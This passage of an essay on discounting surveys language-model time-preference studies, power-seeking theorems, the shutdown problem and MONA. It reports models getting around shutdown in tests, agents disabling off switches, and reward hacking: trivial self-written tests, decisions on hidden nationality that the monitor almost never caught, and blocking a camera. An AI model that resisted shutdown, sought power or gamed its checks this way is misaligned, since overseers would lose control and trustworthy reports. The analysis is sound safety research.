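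The lowest wage an agent accepts reveals its discount factor. Suppose the benefit is 50 and offers of 100 and 200 are equally likely. Accepting 100 is worth 100/(1−γ). For an agent that is just indifferent, waiting must be worth the same:

100/(1−γ) = 50 + γ × 150/(1−γ)

This gives γ = 0.5, so an agent that turns down 100 must have a discount factor above 0.5. Cook and colleagues used normally distributed offers and added a small daily chance of death, which they accounted for separately.

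The average discount factors they inferred were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 per period, much lower than usual estimates for people. But the basic prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, which requires no discounting except for the chance of death. The low estimates may therefore reflect bad calculation more than impatience. Nearly all the models also sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of patience can justify.

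The estimates also changed when the researchers described the same problem as the sale of a financial asset. Microsoft's Phi-4 family is a useful case because it includes a standard model, a version trained for reasoning, and a "Plus" version with additional reinforcement learning. The table gives the discount factors that Cook and colleagues' regression implies under typical conditions.

| Model | Job search | Selling an asset |
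|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Phi-4 is the least patient of the three in one version of the problem and the most patient in the other. Comparing Reasoning with Reasoning Plus is the closest this literature comes to measuring time preference before and after reinforcement learning. From Reasoning to Reasoning Plus, the estimate falls by 0.09 in the job search and rises by 0.11 in the asset sale, but both changes could be noise. Cook and colleagues were not testing the effect of reinforcement learning, and their estimates use only the cases in which a model's choices made sense. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but it measures attitudes to risk.

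Steering was unreliable here too. It could shift Phi-4's discount factor over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3. A vector built to represent risk tolerance worked about as well as one built to represent patience, so it's unclear which of the two the models were responding to.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three newer models play games of up to five rounds. In one game, two players draw on a shared stock, and taking too much now leaves less for later rounds. A player that takes a lot may be impatient, plan only one round ahead, or care little about the other player. Abels and colleagues therefore jointly estimated a discount factor, the probability of one-step planning, and the player's social and environmental values, though they acknowledge that the data can't fully separate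 these quantities.

The main finding is that the models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in questionnaires, but gave almost all the weight to their own in the games. Even in the final round, with no later rounds to plan for, they earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. By contrast, behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in the others fairly well. If time preference works the same way, a questionnaire about cents and weeks may be a poor guide to how an agent uses its own early turns.

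### Whose preference is it?

A model that chooses $20 today over $25 next month may be predicting what a typical person would say, advising a user about the user's money, or expressing a preference that guides its own actions. Most of the tests above can't show which of these it is doing. When researchers asked one model how it knew which option it would choose, it replied that it had no personal preferences and no use for money.

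Changing the person in the question would help identify the first two. If a model is imitating people, its answers should match what is known about the group it is asked to represent. If it is advising, its answers should depend on the user's finances. Suppose a user can have £1,000 now or £1,100 in a year. If the user has savings that earn 4%, the £1,000 would grow to only £1,040, so the user should wait. If the user has a card debt at 25%, the £1,000 would pay off debt that would otherwise grow to £1,250, so the user should take the money now. A good adviser would give both answers, and neither would reveal the adviser's own time preference.

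If a model has a time preference of its own, it should appear in what the model does when nobody asks about time. For example, researchers could give a coding agent a task that it can finish with a quick patch in 10 minutes or a reusable tool in 30. The tool would save 10 minutes on each later task. The researchers would tell the agent in some runs that five more tasks were coming, and in others that there were none. The instructions must not tell it to minimise total time, because it might then build the tool only to follow them. The researchers should also check that the agent can predict the savings. An agent that builds the tool only when later tasks are coming is giving weight to later results. Varying the number of tasks and the wait before them would show how much weight it gives them.

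*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model says with what it does by measuring how much more probability the model gives to a wrong option when it acts than when it judges, first with a temptation and then without it. In the base version of OLMo-3, before post-training, the gap was 0.041 with the temptation and 0.024 without it, so more than half of the gap came from addressing the model as the one who acts. A study of time preference would need the same control, with the model both acting and advising in cases where waiting brings a benefit and in matched cases where it doesn't.

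### The missing link to training settings

No published study appears to connect a language model's measured time preference to the discount factor, learning rate or episode length used to train it. Studies of time preference test finished models, while the training experiments in earlier sections measure task success, response length or cooperation. Nobody yet knows whether changing one of these settings makes a language model more or less patient.

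This gap is easy to miss because economists and reinforcement learning engineers both use the term "discount factor". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat it as part of what an agent wants, while engineers often treat it as a number to tune. In a conventional value learner, the tuned number can also describe the agent's preferences, because the agent acts on its discounted values. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) trains reinforcement learning agents with a range of discount functions and reproduces human-like preference reversals. Developers usually train language models with γ = 1 (no discounting), and even a lower γ would discount rewards over tokens or turns, while the questionnaires ask about weeks and dollars.

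Ma and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5 with γ = 0.95 per turn and others with γ = 1, which provides some of the models needed for a first test. Researchers could give both sets the coding choice above, first with the benefit a few turns later and then with it a few days later. If the γ = 0.95 copies invest less only when the benefit is many turns away, they have learned to save turns. If they also neglect benefits that are days away but only one turn later, the training discount has generalized to calendar time. Since the γ = 1 copies were better at the tasks, the comparison should include only cases where both sets forecast the benefit correctly.

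Finding no difference would be informative only if the test could detect one. To check this, researchers could fine-tune one more copy of the model directly on patient choices and see whether the test detects the change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, similarly fine-tuned a model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched those targets.

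To test the effect of episode length separately, researchers could reward one set of copies after every task and give another set a single reward after ten linked tasks, with the same total amount of practice. They would then give both sets a series of thirty tasks. If the second set builds tools that become useful only after the tenth task, it is planning beyond the length of any episode it was trained on.

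## What discounting does to arguments that agents seek power

Money, allies and computing power help with almost any goal, but the benefits mostly come later. An agent that cares only about its next reward has little reason to gather them, so arguments that capable AI agents will seek power depend on how much weight those agents give to the future.

The arguments usually start from instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012. Staying switched on is the standard example, since a robot that has been shut down can't fetch the coffee. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, with the discount factor γ as one of the variables.

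### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take a state s and suppose that the agent could have any of many reward functions. For each reward function R, work out V*(s), the best return the agent could get from s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a discounted total into a reward per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

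Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down for good. Each room has an entrance, where the agent can't stay, and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in one inner state but must leave the other after a single step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1 that stays the same throughout the run.

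A shut-down agent receives one such number forever, which averages 1/2. An agent inside the right-hand room can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. Now put the agent in the inner state on the left where it can stay. On the next step it can take the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. One step later it is back where it began, whether it stayed put or went and returned, and the reward there averages 1/2. This pattern repeats, so

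POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

| γ | Shut down | Restricted state (left) | Free state (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| near 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The restriction only matters from the second step onwards, so it doesn't affect an agent that looks only one step ahead. It lowers a patient agent's POWER by about an eighth, from 2/3 to 7/12.

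POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, not how likely it is to go there, and the two differ most at low γ. At γ = 0, an agent at the start compares only the rewards for the two entrances and for shutting down. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent goes left, goes right or shuts down with equal probability, even though the rooms have more POWER than the shut-down state. As γ approaches 1, the rewards at the entrances stop mattering and the agent picks the best place to spend the rest of the run. Averaged over all possible rewards, it then goes right 47% of the time, goes left 29% and shuts down 24%.

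### Power in a maze

In computer experiments with a 31-cell maze, γ changed which positions had the most POWER. At each step the agent could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and each cell had a random reward. With γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions all over the maze, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. With γ = 0.99, it was highest in a few cells near the centre, from which the agent could reach the rest of the maze quickly. The experimenters suggested that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few places, but cautioned that experiments with a single agent couldn't establish this.

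The discount factor also affects how much POWER differs between cells. For γ near 0, POWER is the average of the best reward available on the next step. This is 4/5 at a junction with three exits, where the agent has four options including staying, and 2/3 at a dead end, where it has two. For γ near 1, the agent can walk to the best cell in the maze and stay there, so its POWER approaches 31/32 wherever it starts. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move back and forth between two states in single steps, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring cells in this maze can therefore differ by at most 0.01. The central cells still rank highest, but a patient agent loses very little by starting elsewhere because it can undo any move. It can lose much more from a change it can't undo, such as being shut down.

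Later experiments put two agents with unrelated goals in the same maze, one standing for a human and the other for an AI that learned much faster. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. When the agents could pass through each other, this conflict was weaker for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones. Preventing them from occupying the same cell increased the conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI gained POWER by standing where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. It eased the conflict between short-sighted agents, since both did better by keeping apart. In this maze, a longer horizon made the agents more competitive when one could restrict the other for a long time, but not always.

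### What "most reward functions" means

The percentages for the two rooms assume that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues avoid this assumption by taking any reward function and listing all the versions produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. An option counts as better for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, it is better under at least as many shuffled versions as it is worse. "Most" can therefore mean an even split, and showing that it means "nearly all" requires further argument.

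A reward function that gives 1 to both inner states on the left and 0 to everything else favours going left. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces one that favours going right. Every reward function that favours left has a partner of this kind, because the right-hand room contains a copy of everything the agent can do on the left. The right-hand room also offers something extra, so swapping the rewards of a function that favours right doesn't always produce one that favours left. The copy matches the original step by step, so at every γ, most reward functions favour right over left, in this weak sense that allows ties.

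Shutting down has no such copy in either room. The shut-down agent starts to collect its permanent reward on the next step, while an agent that goes right has to pass through the entrance first. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a different result, about agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run (their γ = 1 case). Rewards along the way don't affect that average. They prove that if there are at least two states where such an agent could remain forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. An agent can't leave the shut-down state, so under most reward functions it should avoid shutting down.

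The preference for the rooms over shutdown doesn't follow at every discount rate, although *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of these arguments, describes it as doing so. If two of the eight states have a reward of 0 and the other six have a reward of 1, there are 28 possible assignments. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal and going right is not in seven of them, while the reverse is true in only six. In six of the seven that favour shutdown, the right-hand entrance has a reward of 0, and in the other, both of the room's inner states do. If the agent maximises its average reward instead, the entrance's reward doesn't matter. Going right is then optimal and shutting down is not in seven assignments, and the reverse is true in one.

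This example relies on ties between many equal rewards, and when γ is close to 1, a bad entrance makes very little difference to the agent's return. It doesn't give us reason to expect patient agents to shut themselves down. But it does mean that the "every γ" results can't support the argument about shutdown, which depends on the results for agents that don't discount at all.

It is partly an open question how far those results extend below γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so a state with strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also has more at values close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether results about optimal choices carry over in the same way. They also warn that seeking POWER can be a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions that give very high returns from a state can raise its POWER even if the optimal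 policies for most reward functions go elsewhere. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents".

### How far away the options are

How close to 1 γ has to be depends on how long the agent must wait before its extra options become available. Suppose an agent can shut down now or walk along a corridor of d states that ends at 100 rooms, any of which it can stay in. All the rewards are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The best of 100 rooms has an average reward of 100/101. The corridor states average 1/2 and together carry a fraction 1−γᵈ of the total weight, which leaves γᵈ for the room. The average reward per step for walking is therefore

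(1−γᵈ) × 1/2 + γᵈ × 100/101

A random number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold c with probability 1−c, so the chance that shutting down is the better choice is

1/2 − γᵈ × (100/101 − 1/2)

| Corridor length (steps) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 32% | 6% |

With γ = 0.99, almost all reward functions favour staying on if the 100 rooms are one step away, but nearly a third favour shutdown if the rooms are 100 steps away. If the rooms had no effect on the agent's choice, half would favour shutdown.

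These figures depend heavily on treating the 100 rooms as 100 separate states. Thorstad makes this objection with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shut-down state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the agent can stay in any of them, then as γ approaches 1, entering Dreamland is the best choice 91% of the time, because it contains the best available reward in 1,000 cases out of 1,100. Shutting down was the best choice only about 1% of the time, although the agent is equally harmless in both. At γ = 0 the chance stays at 50%, because the agent compares only two next rewards. So the predictions are most sensitive to how the modeller divides the world into states when γ is close to 1, which is also where they predict the most power-seeking.

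Thorstad says this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could make them safe by offering it. If agents would see that all of Dreamland's states are much alike, then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether they would avoid shutdown. The second answer is more plausible. An agent that wants to cure patients will find none in Dreamland, however many states it has. Wanting to cure patients also gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but that reason doesn't depend on the number of states.

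A similar problem arises for a chatbot whose state is the full text of the conversation so far, and which can go on writing even after the customer has left. Every message leads to a new state with the same number of possible continuations. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all states then have equal POWER at every γ, so the theory doesn't predict that the chatbot will favour any message. If the operators can switch it off and end its ability to write, being off leaves fewer continuations, so staying on has more POWER again. A modeller has to decide what counts as a state before the theorems can predict anything about power.

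### When gaining power is worth the wait

The discount factor has a clearer effect when the payoff from power is known. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step at present. It could instead spend d steps earning nothing while it gathers resources, and then earn G per step from then on. Carrying on as before is worth 1/(1−γ), and gathering resources is worth γᵈG/(1−γ), so gathering pays if γᵈG > 1, or

γ > G^(−1/d)

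| Steps spent gaining power | Twice the income | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

Each entry is the discount factor above which the agent should make the investment. For a tenfold gain, an agent with γ = 0.95 should spend ten steps but not 100. Discounting therefore protects much better against slow gains in power than against fast ones. If a tenfold gain took a single step, only a γ below 0.1 would deter the agent, and an agent that impatient would be useless for most tasks.

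Increasing the size of the gain does less than speeding it up. The longest wait an agent should accept is the half-life of its discounting multiplied by log₂G. A doubling of income is worth one half-life, a tenfold gain about 3.3 and a thousandfold gain about 10. More capable agents could weaken the protection in both ways, but mainly by needing fewer steps. (As with any horizon, the protection also depends on how much time a step covers.)

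The formula also applies to investments that designers want. An agent that will spend ten steps building a tool that doubles its output needs γ above 0.933. The same agent should be willing to spend up to 33 steps on a tenfold gain from any source, including one its designers would forbid. No single discount factor can make the agent pursue the wanted gain but not the forbidden one if the forbidden gain is quicker or larger.

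Oversight can lower the chance that an attempt to gain power succeeds. If that chance is p, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, the condition becomes γᵈpG > 1. With G = 10 and a 20% chance of success, the agent needs a γ above 0.933 for a ten-step attempt to be worthwhile, compared with 0.794 if success is certain. If the chance of success is below 10%, the attempt isn't worthwhile at any discount factor. A high enough chance of being caught can therefore deter even an agent that doesn't discount at all, but only if being caught ends its rewards.

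For an agent trained without discounting in episodes of N steps, the end of the episode sets the limit. Gathering resources for d steps pays if (N−d)G > N, so

d < N(1 − 1/G)

In a 100-step episode, an undiscounted agent should spend up to 89 steps on a tenfold gain. It should ignore any gain that takes 100 steps or more, whatever its size, but the episode boundary gives almost no protection against gains that can be completed within the episode. All these thresholds depend on the agent's own time preference, which may not match the γ or the episode length that its trainers chose.

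An agent can increase its future income by seizing a data centre, but also by taking a course or writing better software, which need not harm anyone. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the formula, an agent with similar concerns would subtract a large penalty for the harm done, and a high γ might not outweigh it. Whether AI agents will have such concerns depends on their training and can't be inferred from the discount factor.

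### Patience and the off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studies the narrower question of what an agent would give up to influence whether someone shuts it down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that patience can lead an agent to interfere with its off switch, even though doing so takes time and energy it could use to pursue its goals.

In his example, an agent discovers facts and would rather discover 101 on the second step than 50 on the first. It places no value on a final step with no discoveries, so it doesn't care whether it shuts down before or after such a step. It must then prefer finding nothing now and 101 facts next to finding 50 facts now and then shutting down. If it can prevent the shutdown only by using the time it would have spent finding the 50 facts, it will prevent the shutdown.

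The general theorem needs several assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It can compare any two prospects, so it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when the shutdown happens.
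- It is at least minimally patient, which means that it will sometimes accept less now for more later.

Thornley proves from certain assumptions that an agent will in some cases give something up to control whether it is shut down, and that a more patient agent will give up more. In these cases, the agent acts to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, and to cause shutdown if it prefers to stop.

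Suppose an agent with exponential discounting earns a reward of 1 for each step it works and will be shut down after d steps. It can work until then, which is worth (1−γᵈ)/(1−γ), or spend all d steps disabling its off switch and work forever afterwards, which is worth γᵈ/(1−γ). Disabling the switch is better if γᵈ > 1/2, which means that d is less than the half-life of the agent's discounting. At γ = 0.99, d must be less than 69 steps.

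Impatience therefore works as a safeguard only if interfering with the switch is slow. If interfering takes one step, the agent leaves the switch alone only when γ is below 0.5. Thornley calls training impatient agents a promising option but points out that the less patient they are, the less useful they are. He thinks the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

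In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's framework leaves out what an agent might learn from being asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Such an agent would violate the assumption that only its achievements and the time of shutdown matter. A request is also evidence, because people who urgently want to switch an agent off may have seen a danger that it has missed.

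The second point complicates the role of patience. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and does count harm to others as a loss. After a request to shut down, it believes that carrying on has a 20% chance of causing, 50 steps later, a harm of 1,000.

| γ | Value of carrying on | Expected harm, discounted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | Carries on |
| 0.99 | 100 | 121 | Shuts down |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 190 | Carries on |

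The agent ignores the warning at γ = 0.9 because the harm is too far away, and at γ = 0.999 because an endless stream of later rewards outweighs a single harm. It is safer at γ = 0.99, where it heeds the warning. A request can only have this effect if the agent trusts it and cares about the harm, and Thornley doubts that developers can yet be confident of instilling such concerns strongly and generally enough.

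Another approach is to drop the assumption that the agent can compare any two prospects. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to extend the run. Training rewarded them for choosing short and long runs equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible within each. They learned to do both almost optimally. An agent like this has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, whereas a discounting agent always has some reason, however small.

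Thorstad objects that these agents still choose the short run half the time, even when pressing the button would let them collect far more coins. An ordinary agent would press it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Discounting has a different one, since it makes an agent neglect late rewards even when nobody is going to shut it down. The grid results are also weak evidence of how either method would work in a large model that has learned for itself what counts as a longer run.

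### From possible goals to trained agents

Theorems about most reward functions don't directly show what any particular agent will do. An earlier critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), describes someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these options favour something other than helping, but this doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to attack her. Designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling values either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

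Tarsney (2025) partly defends the argument that agents seek power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance of what an agent wants. His agents maximise the expected value of a final outcome rather than a discounted stream of rewards, and he shows that power, under several definitions, is useful for most such goals. But he proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank every set of options. Without knowing the agent's goals, an observer often can't tell which option gives it more power. The idea that agents seek power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

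Discounting probably makes such rankings harder. An agent that gains power first can still reach everything it could have reached before, and more, if delay doesn't matter, but if it does, the agent has lost the early rewards and its new options no longer include all the old ones. Whether gaining power is worthwhile then depends on the agent's γ and the size of the gain, as in the investment formula. Neither problem offers much reassurance about an agent that could quickly gain near-total control.

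The theorems of Turner and colleagues also concern optimal policies, while trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends them to many other decision-making procedures. The main requirement is that changing some parameter can redirect the procedure towards different outcomes, as changing the reward function redirects training. Turner also shows that a larger share of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. These results answer the objection that only perfect optimisers would seek power, but they don't show that developers are likely to choose those settings. Thorstad argues that the step from these results to advanced trained agents needs a separate argument.

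Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar attempted that step in 2023 with a theorem that does depend on γ. As Thorstad sets it out, training fixes how an agent behaves in the states it visited but leaves open the rewards it has learned for other states. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If γ is high enough, any learned reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward of the shut-down state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If training is equally likely to produce either version, at least half of such agents will avoid shutdown, and more will if there are many states to return to.

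An example shows why γ has to be high. Suppose that after the swap, shutting down gives 0, the other state gives 1 at every step, and reaching that state takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 1. The agent should make the journey only if γ¹⁰ > 1/2, or γ above about 0.933. With a lower γ, it would shut down under both versions.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that both versions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before. Trained models do apply what they have learned to new cases, so the assumption looks too strong for situations that resemble training. It is harder to reject for situations that training could not have covered, such as a real opportunity for an agent to take control of its own off switch.

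Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though not in ways that require a long horizon. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by also explaining how to let the shutdown happen.

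The models had been told to solve the problems, so even a model that valued only the next problem or two would have had a reason to avoid the shutdown. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these models seek power for the long term. It also suggests that shortening an agent's horizon won't prevent shutdown resistance when the task is unfinished and avoiding the shutdown takes only a step or two.

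## Training on immediate reward with an overseer's judgement of the future

An agent trained only on immediate reward ignores both useful and harmful investments, unless the reward includes a forecast. The corridor robot's reward included one, because its trainer scored each step by where it led. Some safety researchers propose deliberately training capable agents this way, so that training rewards them for looking ahead only where an overseer can see why doing so is useful.

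### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of the idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014). An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the move he expects Hugh to rate highest, which may not be the best move. The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable.

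Hugh still benefits because he doesn't have to rate the actions himself. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after several hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers. Christiano also expected mistakes in this design to do less harm. If Hugh would rate actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem.

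The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9, and Arthur stops.

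In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Christiano's agent predicts ratings and acts on the predictions, while MONA uses an overseer's ratings as rewards for training a neural network. Christiano also let his overseer, Hugh, use hindsight, which MONA rules out.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several necessary steps to get high reward in a way the designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues assume that people can judge a single action more easily than a long plan, partly because a plan's early steps can interfere with the evidence people use to judge the later ones.

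### Two objectives

Ordinary training looks for the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the episode. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

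Suppose an agent can start a task with action A or B. Action A leads to a reward of 10 after twenty steps, through a trick nobody has foreseen. Action B leads to a reward of 5 without any trick. The overseer gives A an approval of 2, because it looks rather pointless, and gives B an approval of 5.

Under ordinary training, the agent tries A and later receives the reward of 10, which the algorithm adds to the return for A. This makes A more likely, even if no human understands why it worked. Under MONA, the overseer scores A without knowing about that reward, and the algorithm credits the reward only to the action that immediately earned it. B has the higher score, so B becomes more likely. A later success can make A more attractive only if the overseer could predict it.

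An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent that maximises the MONA objective does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value of the next state under the expert's policy. The agent is optimal if approval equals the next state's value under the best possible policy.

In the corridor, the robot can improve on the overseer's policy one step at a time, but it misses a plan that pays off only if it departs from that policy several times in a row. Suppose the overseer would take the near charger from the starting point but would keep walking to the fast one from anywhere further right. With γ = 0.9 in the overseer's forecast, stepping right gets an approval of 6.56 and docking at the near charger, on the left, gets 4, so the robot goes right and does better than the overseer would. Now suppose the overseer would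 turn back from anywhere in the corridor. Stepping right then gets an approval of only 3.24, because the robot would reach the near charger two steps late, so it goes left.

### What each agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training credits to the action. They prove the following for any single action.

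| What the agent could influence | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The state that the action directly produces | Incentive | Incentive |
| The reward and approval for this action | Incentive | Incentive |
| All later states | Incentive | No incentive |
| All later rewards and approvals | Incentive | No incentive |

The proof depends on which rewards count towards an action. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward. All of these rewards count, so every state along the way is worth controlling. In MONA, an action still affects later states, but only the immediate reward counts.

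The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. But it has no incentive to use that action to make the overseer easier to fool at the next step, because training doesn't credit an action with approval the overseer gives later.

The theorem also depends on the overseer scoring the action before seeing what happens. If the overseer waits, the action can also influence the approval through later states, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

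### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the language-model experiments, each step had its own score under both methods, which differed only in whether the second step's reward counted towards the first. These experiments therefore also test whether scoring each step is enough to prevent multi-step hacking when later rewards still count.

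In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The test score counted one-tenth as much as the program score.

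Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 for trivial ones. MONA credits the step with 0.09 in both cases, so the model has no incentive to choose trivial tests, though it isn't penalised for writing them.

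The researchers trained ten runs with each method. Models trained the ordinary way scored higher than MONA models on the tests they wrote themselves but lower on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. After about 500 training steps, one ordinarily trained model, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA models also tried trivial tests during training, but the training did not reinforce them.

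The researchers prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had something left to learn, and they acknowledge that this probably affected what it explored. The result shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of hacking, but it provides little evidence of how often it would arise in a normal coding model.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

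In five runs, ordinary training produced models that scored well above 0.4, although the monitor almost never objected. These models' scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, which shows that nationality influenced the decisions. The five MONA models scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor probably did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so removing the monitor would probably not have solved the problem.

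### The camera gridworld and the choice of horizon

The third setting allows much longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid can push two boxes into a hole in view of a camera. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for each step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can push in both if it first blocks the camera with a box.

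Suppose the intended plan takes 6 steps, while the hack delivers the first box at step 14 and the second at step 20. The total reward is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for the intended plan and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 for the hack, so an agent that maximises reward over the whole episode should block the camera.

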